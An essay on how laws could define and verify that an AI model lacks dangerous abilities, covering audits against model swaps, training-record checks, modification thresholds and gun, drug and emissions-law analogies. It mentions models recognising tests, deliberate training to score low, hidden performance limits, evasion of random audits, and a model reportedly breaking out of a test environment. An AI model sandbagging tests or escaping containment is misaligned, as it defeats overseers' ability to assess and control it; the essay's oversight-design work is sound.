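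A rare swap is harder to detect. If the company uses another model for 1% of requests, an inspector who could recognise every one of that model's answers would need about 300 random requests for a 95% chance of catching at least one. But a company that recognises the inspector's account can send those requests to the certified model. The inspector should therefore use ordinary customer accounts or rerun real requests from the company's logs.

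For a tax assistant, fingerprints, occasional surprise comparisons and a penalty for lying would be enough. For a hosted model certified as unable to help make a weapon, protected hardware seems worth its cost despite the known attacks on it, because an attack would require deliberate fraud that employees might report.

### Checking what a model learned from

A developer that says it filtered virology out of a model's training data is claiming both that the data set contains no virology and that it trained the model only on that data set.

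The inspector can check what the data contains by running a filter over it. At the chip prices used earlier, repeating the filtering for one of the *Deep Ignorance* models would cost less than $600. Persuading the company to let an inspector read its data would be harder, because the company may consider the data a trade secret or may not have had the right to use it.

Researchers have proposed that the company keep a training record that an inspector can use to check that the model came from that data. Before training, the company fingerprints the data and fixes the order in which it will feed the data to the model. During training, it regularly saves and fingerprints the weights. Afterwards, the inspector picks some stretches of training at random, reruns each from its saved starting point, and checks that the resulting weights nearly match the recorded ones. The inspector can't require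 an exact match because chips can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next.

If the company falsified a fraction f of the stretches and the inspector reruns m of them, the probability of catching at least one is about

1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

Rerunning 50 of 1,000 equal stretches of a 10²⁵ FLOP run would use 5% of the original computing and cost roughly $700,000 to $1.4 million at the same prices. The inspector would have a 99.5% chance of catching a company that falsified a tenth of the run, but only a 5% chance if the company falsified a single stretch.

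A check that takes less computing relies on a model's tendency to predict text unusually well just after training on it. The inspector can test whether each saved version of the model shows this effect for the documents the company says it had just read. This can expose documents that the company listed but never used. It is less useful for finding small amounts of text that the company used but never listed, which the inspector would need to find to enforce a block-list.

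One stretch in the example takes 10²² FLOP, about 800 times as much as the fine-tuning that restored hazardous biology to the *Deep Ignorance* models. A company could therefore hide forbidden fine-tuning of that size within one stretch and would probably escape the random checks. If it did the fine-tuning after the last saved version, the regulator would detect it from the fingerprint.

Researchers have tried these methods mostly on small models. The company also has to start the training log before training begins, so they do little for models that already exist.

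### When the model changes

Companies and their customers often alter models. The Commission's guidelines, as PYMNTS quotes them, treat a company that modifies somebody else's model as its provider only if the modification causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission estimates this by checking whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

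The lower of those fallback thresholds is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, which would cost roughly $46,000 to $93,000 at the prices used earlier. The fine-tuning that restored hazardous biology used about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so it would not count under either threshold. The lower threshold is about 2,600 times that amount, and the threshold for a model with systemic risk is about 260,000 times that amount.

The threshold makes sense for its present purpose. A modifier that crosses it has to document its changes, and requiring that of every firm that fine-tunes a chatbot would be unreasonable. The general wording about capabilities and systemic risk could also cover a small modification that restored knowledge of dangerous viruses. But a modifier that stayed far below the threshold would have a good argument that it didn't have to report the change, and the inspector might never learn of it.

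The original developer has even more freedom. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the guidelines consider a model to be the same model after any later training by its original provider. If a narrowness certificate used that definition, a company could certify a model and then train it in virology, and the certificate would still cover it.

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, suggest measuring how much the model's behaviour has changed. They wrote the study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre and leave the thresholds to policymakers. Their preferred method gives the model a score in each of the four domains described earlier, before and after the change, and adds up the differences:

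d = |change in domain 1| + … + |change in domain 4|

If a model's scores rise by 0.1 in two domains and 0.2 in a third, d is 0.4. A regulator would have to measure from the certified version each time, because a company could otherwise make ten small changes that each passed.

This suits a law about generality, as Pacchiardi and colleagues intended. But the four domains leave out biology, so a model could relearn everything about a virus while d stayed close to zero.

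They also describe a measure called CAPA, which compares two models' answers question by question:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two unrelated models would pick the same option if they had the same accuracies as the two being compared. Suppose the certified model guesses on a four-option virology test and gets 25%, while the modified one gets 70%. If their choices are unrelated, they agree on 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.30 ÷ 3 = 25% of questions. That equals the expected agreement, so κ is 0. An unmodified copy that always picked the same options would score 1, so the regulator could easily detect the change.

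The standard version of CAPA can miss a match because it uses the probability a model gives each option instead of its final choice. A model that knows nothing about a subject may give every option 25%, and κ is then 0 even when the inspector compares the model with an exact copy of itself. For a subject the model isn't supposed to know, the inspector should compare final choices or check whether the model's score has gone up.

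Testing every update takes time, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider using the amount of fine-tuning to predict how much a model's behaviour will change. They know of no technique that can guarantee in advance how far a given amount of training will change a model, and doubt that one will exist soon. Until one does, a company that wants to keep its certificate should rerun the tests on the forbidden subject, including the attempts at fine-tuning, every time it changes the weights.

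## How could a statute word the test?

Almost any model can gain abilities with enough further training, so a statute that forbids certain abilities has to define how easy they must be to add for a model to violate it. The Sanders-Casar summary uses the word "easily". American gun laws have used "readily" since 1968, and judges have had to decide how much time, skill and equipment that allows. Drug regulators have dealt with the related problem of people tampering with painkillers, and car regulators with cars that behave differently under test.

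### How ready is "readily"?

The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire a projectile, and a separate federal law covers any weapon that "can be readily restored" to automatic fire. Neither law defines "readily." In the Supreme Court's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), gun makers and hobbyists argued that the 1968 Act could never cover a kit of parts. Seven of the nine justices disagreed, because some kits are so easy to finish. One person built a pistol from a popular kit in 21 minutes with common tools, without having seen the kit before.

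The justices compared the kit to starter guns, which the Act itself lists as weapons. A person with no special knowledge can convert a starter gun in less than an hour, and assembling the kit took no more effort.

Lower courts have allowed much more work. The Ninth Circuit allowed two hours in *United States v. TRW Rifle 7.62x51mm Caliber* (2006), and the Sixth Circuit allowed six in *United States v. One TRW, Model M14, 7.62 Caliber Rifle* (2006).

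| Effort the conversion took | Court | "Readily"? |
|---|---|---|
| 21 minutes, by a novice with common tools | Supreme Court | Yes |
| Two hours, by a skilled worker with ordinary tools | Ninth Circuit | Yes |
| Up to six hours, by a gunsmith | Sixth Circuit | Yes |
| An eight-hour day in a properly equipped machine shop | Eighth Circuit | Yes |
| Four to more than 30 hours, by an expert with tools costing up to $65,000 and parts unavailable in the country | District court | No |

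Of the jobs that counted as "readily" done, the longest took about 23 times as long as the shortest. One judge on the Sixth Circuit panel dissented, arguing that four to six hours of an expert gunsmith's time isn't "readily". ATF, the federal firearms agency, concedes in a handbook that the "case law is not specific".

Still, the courts have worked out which factors to consider. The Sixth Circuit lists time, ease, expertise, equipment, the availability of parts, expense, how much of the weapon has to change, and whether the work might ruin it. All eight apply to a model. Training data corresponds to the missing parts, and for some of the locked models described earlier, the training that would unlock the model also ruins it.

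In the Ninth Circuit case, the owner's expert said that returning the rifle to its full military specification would take about five hours. The court considered this irrelevant because the statute required only that the rifle fire automatically. Similarly, a model that has unlearned virology can be dangerous without recovering everything it once knew.

But the Sixth Circuit also judged effort relative to the object. It suggested that ten hours and $500 would probably be a "ready" restoration for a car but not for a skateboard. This reasoning could give badly wrong results for AI. If a model cost $100 million to train and a team could restore its hacking skills for $1 million, the restoration might count as "ready" because it is cheap relative to the model, even though few criminals have $1 million to spend.

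The word "readily" also covers more as technology improves. In 1968, the equipment for making a reliable gun at home cost too much for most people. In 2021, police sent more than 19,000 untraceable home-made guns for tracing, up from about 1,600 in 2017. Congress didn't have to amend the Act to cover the new kits. But nobody can say exactly where "readily" stops applying. The Supreme Court compared the problem to taking grains from a heap of sand until it stops being a heap, and left harder cases for later.

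California has been more specific. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1127 (Gabriel)* (2025) analyses a bill to stop dealers from selling pistols that owners can turn into machine guns "by hand or with common household tools". The bill became law in October 2025, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*, and the sales ban applies from July 2026, according to CalMatters. Under the version the committee analysed, a plastic notch moulded into the frame as a safeguard doesn't exempt a pistol. A statute on AI could likewise list safeguards that don't count, such as standing instructions given to a model with published weights.

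An important difference from guns is that every kit buyer has to do the work and gets only one gun, while the first person to restore a model's lost ability can post the altered weights online for everyone else to download. A statute should therefore measure the effort of the first skilled person, and treat the model as having the ability once somebody publishes a working alteration.

### Painkillers that resist tampering

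Some opioid painkillers come in forms that are hard to crush or dissolve, which makes them harder to snort or inject. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance in 2015 on what a maker must show before describing such a drug as abuse-deterrent. Laboratory staff try to defeat the formulation, first with simple methods and then with harder ones. Other studies measure how quickly the drug reaches the blood after tampering, and how much experienced recreational users like it compared with an ordinary version. Once the drug is on sale, the maker has to study whether abuse falls.

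The FDA says that "abuse-deterrent" doesn't mean abuse-proof. The claim is relative, so a drug maker can prove it. A developer could similarly show that its model is much harder to misuse than an unprotected one, without having to show that misuse is impossible.

The experience with tamper-resistant opioids is a warning, however. Purdue Pharma replaced OxyContin with a tamper-resistant version in 2010. Snorting and injecting declined, but people could still swallow too many pills, and some switched to heroin. Economists who compared US states found that heroin deaths rose more where OxyContin misuse had been more common. A new formulation of another opioid, Opana ER, led users to switch from snorting to injecting, and outbreaks of HIV and hepatitis C followed. In 2017 the FDA asked the maker to stop selling it.

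Users could switch models as easily as drug users switch drugs. If people can download a free model with the same ability, removing that ability from one product protects few people, even if the product passes every test. A statute therefore needs to require follow-up studies as well as tests before release. But while the FDA could have the opioid Opana ER taken off the shelves, nobody can recall published weights, so the evidence before an open model's release has to be much stronger.

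### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software used clues such as speed and steering to detect the official emissions test. The cars met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides during the test but emitted up to 40 times that limit on the road. University researchers found the excess emissions by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving, and in 2017 the company pleaded guilty and agreed to a criminal fine of $2.8 billion.

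US regulations call such software a defeat device, which they define as a design element that makes emission controls less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. They make exceptions, such as when the engine needs protection from damage. The definition depends on what the device does, so a regulator doesn't have to prove what the engineers intended. Manufacturers also have to list and justify the parts of the design that adjust the controls, and the regulator can test a car under any conditions it chooses.

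An AI statute could copy most of this. It could require a developer to declare every password, filter and hidden limit that changes how well a model performs, with heavy penalties for leaving one out. Under that rule, the developer would have had to declare the invisible limit on Claude Fable 5 described earlier. The statute could also let inspectors compare test results with records of real use.

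Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise emissions tests, but a model can learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it. Leading models now often identify a situation as a possible test, so a ban on models that recognise tests would cover nearly all leading models. The statute should instead prohibit deliberately training a model to do worse on tests, and require developers to measure and report any unintended change in performance.

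Emissions are also easier to check in real use, because every diesel car produces exhaust whenever someone drives it. If no customer has asked a model to design a weapon, a regulator can't tell from its logs whether it is able to.

### Doctorow's argument

The novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow has argued that rules of this kind misunderstand computers. In a 2011 talk, *The Coming War on General Computation*, he said that a car is still a car after a legislature bans hands-free phones from it. Legislators are mistaken to assume they can restrict a computer the same way, he argued, because nobody knows how to build a general-purpose computer that runs every program except the forbidden ones. He said the closest anyone can get is an ordinary computer with spyware that monitors what the owner does and intervenes when a forbidden program appears.

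The argument is very strong for computers because any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. One that can run a spreadsheet also has all the basic operations needed to run a program that copies films.

A trained model differs from a computer because it has learned some things and not others. It can't recite the details of a laboratory method if they weren't in its training data and it can't work them out from the rest. O'Brien and colleagues built filtered models that do roughly what Doctorow says nobody can make a computer do, so his argument doesn't hold for specialist facts.

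It holds much better for skills. Moonshot's results suggest that a model good at programming already has most of what it needs for hacking, just as the spreadsheet computer has what it needs to copy films.

The argument also applies to open weights, which are a file on somebody's computer. A developer can't sell a computer that will run every training program except the one that restores the model's knowledge of virology. A hosted model can keep its restrictions, but mainly by monitoring users, as Doctorow predicted. Classifiers read what each user types, and the provider may keep a record of it. This may be justified to prevent a biological attack, but a legislature should take the loss of privacy into account.

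Doctorow's conclusion is about what is possible, but most safety law only tries to make harmful acts difficult. Loading a forbidden program onto a computer is easy, whereas retraining a model takes data, skill and chips. A statute can still be useful if it keeps retraining hard enough to stop most people.

### Four ways to word it

A statute could define narrowness by the product's purpose, by how it behaves, by what testers fail to make it do, or by how the developer made it.

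| Wording | Clarity | Cost of proof | Ease of evasion | Ageing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose: "supplied only for help with tax" | Good, but the company writes the description | Very low | Very easy | Hardly changes |
| Observed behaviour: "declines 99% of a stated sample of off-topic questions" | Good, once the law names the sample | Low | Fairly easy, by training for the test | Weakens as new jailbreaks spread |
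| Inability within an effort budget | Good, if the law states the budget, test and score | High, and repeated for each version | Hard, unless the developer hides the ability | A budget in dollars gets stricter every year |
| Required process: "trained without virology papers" | Clear about the data, but not about the ability | High, with records from the start of training | Easy for small amounts of data | Weakens as models infer more from the data that remains |

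Tests based on purpose or observed behaviour suit products that could do little harm outside their subject, because these tests are easy to check and a mistake would have minor consequences. An effort budget makes sense for a short list of severe dangers. A required process works best as supporting evidence, because a developer can follow it exactly and still produce a model with the forbidden ability, as Moonshot did.

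Whether the budget is set in dollars or FLOP affects which models pass over time. At Epoch AI's estimate of how fast computing gets cheaper, $50,000 buys 2.7 times as much computing after three years, so a model that passed in 2026 might fail in 2029 without having changed. That is the right result, because attackers will also be able to buy more computing. A budget set in FLOP would stay the same while the attack it represents became cheaper, so more people could afford to exceed it.

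### An illustrative clause

A clause based on an effort budget could read:

> A model lacks a listed ability if a qualified team appointed by the agency spends the stated budget trying to bring that ability out and cannot raise the model's score on the stated test above the stated limit. The team may use any method open to the people this Act guards against. The finding applies only to the version tested and expires after six months.

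The agency would publish the numbers in a schedule. For example, the budget could be $50,000, with no more than $5,000 for computing, and the team could be two engineers and a specialist working for one month. The score limit could be 40% on a 200-question test where guessing scores 25%.

A statute could call for testing the model with "any method open to the people this Act guards against". A model that scores high after retraining would then fail only if those people could retrain it too.

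Requiring the team to spend the whole budget prevents a token effort but doesn't ensure that the team tries hard, so the agency could pay a bonus for success. The agency should also allow for luck in the test scores. On a 200-question test, the model's best score would have to be about 33% or lower for the agency to be reasonably confident that the model's true ability was below 40%.

Congress would need to give the agency explicit power to set these numbers. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) points out that a 2024 Supreme Court decision weakened agencies' authority to interpret unclear statutes, which makes Congress's choice of wording more important. Congress can still expressly delegate definitions to agencies, so the paper goes too far in saying that lawmakers can no longer leave definitions to them. But Congress can't safely write "easily" and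 assume that judges will accept the agency's interpretation.

### Trying the clause on three models

The tax assistant would almost certainly fail the narrowness test if the listed ability were passing a chemistry exam, because a month is a long time to look for prompts that get past its instructions. But any ordinary chatbot could pass the same exam, so the clause is unsuitable here. A stated purpose and a test with ordinary off-topic questions would be enough.

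An open-weight model with filtered data is the hardest of the three cases. At the rental prices used earlier, $50,000 buys roughly enough computing to train a model the size of the *Deep Ignorance* ones from scratch. If the team did that, a high score would not be evidence about the filtered model, so the schedule needs a separate limit on computing.

Even $5,000 buys more than 100 times the computing used in the longest attack that O'Brien and colleagues reported, so their results don't show whether the models would pass. Good training data might be harder to get than computing, since producing WMDP's data cost more than four times the whole budget. An attacker would pay far less, though, if somebody published a suitable collection.

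Gun law offers an answer to the problem of building from scratch. The Justice Department's rule on unfinished gun parts excludes raw material such as an unformed block of metal (Federal Register, 2022). A machinist could make a gun from the block, but the block isn't what makes that possible. An AI regulator could apply the same idea by having the team spend the same budget on another freely available model of the same size. If the filtered model gives the team no advantage, then, like the block, it isn't what makes the result possible.

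The same rule lets officials consider any tools or instructions a seller supplies with an unfinished part. So if a developer published its filtered weights along with a biology data set and fine-tuning code, testers should be allowed to use all of them.

The clause gives its clearest result for a coding model that supposedly lacks hacking skill. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the exploitation tasks in a test by its developer, Moonshot, before anyone tried to raise its score. It would fail under any limit below 81%, at almost no cost to the agency. It might well pass under two of the other wordings, because Moonshot supplied it for general use and removed hacking material from its training.

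But the limit would be hard to choose. Kimi K3 scored only 33% and still broke out of a test environment. A limit low enough to fail K3 might also fail most models that are good at programming, and the legislature would then ban those models while claiming to ban only hacking.

### Who has to prove it?

In the rifle cases, the government only had to show probable cause. The owner then had to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the seizure was improper. The Sixth Circuit ruled against the owner based largely on his own expert's estimate of how long the work would take.

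A similar arrangement would suit AI, where the developer holds most of the evidence. The developer would pay for the tests and open its records to get a certificate. After that, anyone who wanted it revoked would have to produce a result above the limit. This is fair to the developer and encourages outsiders to look for failures.

Prosecutors can't shift the burden of proof so easily in a criminal case, since they have to prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. If the offence is having a model that somebody could easily modify, a jury would have to decide a technical dispute between experts. A simpler offence would be releasing a model without a valid certificate, which a prosecutor could prove from a public register.

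The clause's six-month expiry works for a hosted model but does little for published weights, because people will keep using the copies they have. If the weights will be published, the budget for testing the model before release should allow for computing getting cheaper over several years.

A statute should give developers a reason to seek a certificate. The obvious one is protection from penalties if a new method later brings out an ability that the testers missed. To keep that protection, the developer should have to report the ability quickly and withdraw the model if it still can. The developer should lose the protection if it hid a relevant test result or trained the model to score low.

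Protection from lawsuits is harder to justify. A developer that couldn't be sued would have little reason to keep looking for problems after the agency's team left. California's gun-industry law offers a compromise. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a court presumes that a company lacked reasonable controls if its conduct created a foreseeable risk and such controls could have substantially reduced that risk. The company then has to prove that its controls were reasonable. An AI developer could use its certificate as part of that proof, but the certificate alone shouldn't be enough.

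### Fair notice and 20 years in prison

Under the Sanders and Casar summary, people could get up to 20 years in prison for trying to build a system that "can easily be modified" to match humans across a broad range of tasks. American courts can strike down a criminal law if it doesn't give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, or is so vague that it invites arbitrary enforcement.

The word "easily" might survive a vagueness challenge. Courts don't require mathematical certainty, and the Federal Register lists many cases in which they rejected the same complaint about "readily". In one, the challengers argued that whether someone can readily convert a magazine depends on that person's knowledge, skill and tools. The court rejected this, partly because there was no evidence that the wording had confused anyone in two decades.

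But the gun laws come with aids to interpretation that the AI phrase lacks. Judges can compare a kit with a starter gun, and they have decades of rulings to work from. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* explains that a company can also submit a product to ATF for classification, along with any tools and instructions it supplies. In the Supreme Court case, Justice Sotomayor relied on this service to dismiss worries about uncertainty, and added that failing to use it might suggest that a manufacturer broke the law willfully.

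Justice Kavanaugh was more worried, writing that the line between covered and uncovered kits "is not entirely clear", although violations can lead to prison. He was reassured that most of the relevant offences require willfulness, meaning that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. But some require only knowledge of the facts, and he thought that using those provisions to prosecute someone unaware of the law could raise a fair notice problem.

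The Sanders-Casar summary doesn't mention willfulness or advance rulings. A drafter could add both and replace "easily" with an effort budget. The phrase "a broad range of domains or tasks" would still need a list of tests, because an effort budget is useful only if the testers know what they are trying to achieve.

Because the ban covers development, a researcher could commit the offence during training, before anyone could test the model. The most serious penalties should therefore depend on something the researcher can know in advance, such as whether the training run has approval or exceeds a computing limit. Test results can then determine what the company may do with the finished model.

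### Rules that don't define AI

Weitzel's *Defining Artificial Intelligence* surveys 100 legal definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used definitions that would cover a cheap calculator or even a sundial, and a third had no definition. Weitzel doubts that a single definition can work in every field, and proposes that drafters decide in each case whether it is worse to cover too much or too little.

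Some laws can avoid the question. In the closing chapter of the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, Nicholas Garcia argues that discrimination, unsafe products and deception existed before AI, and that a law against the harm itself often lasts longer than a law about the technology. For example, early American telecommunications law was written around voice calls on dedicated circuits, and regulators later struggled to fit data networks into it. Garcia also notes that many AI laws depend mainly on other terms, such as "developer" or "consequential decision", and suggests that those terms may sometimes be enough on their own.

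This approach would work well for the tax assistant. A law that made any paid tax adviser responsible for bad advice would cover the company whether it used a general model, a narrow model or human accountants, so nobody would have to decide what counts as off-topic.

Garcia doesn't claim every law can do without a definition. A ban on helping people make nerve agents could apply to software without mentioning AI, but it would mostly take effect after someone had already helped. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know whether it may do so before anyone misuses them, and an agency can't tell it without specifying which models the agency must examine and what those models must be unable to do.
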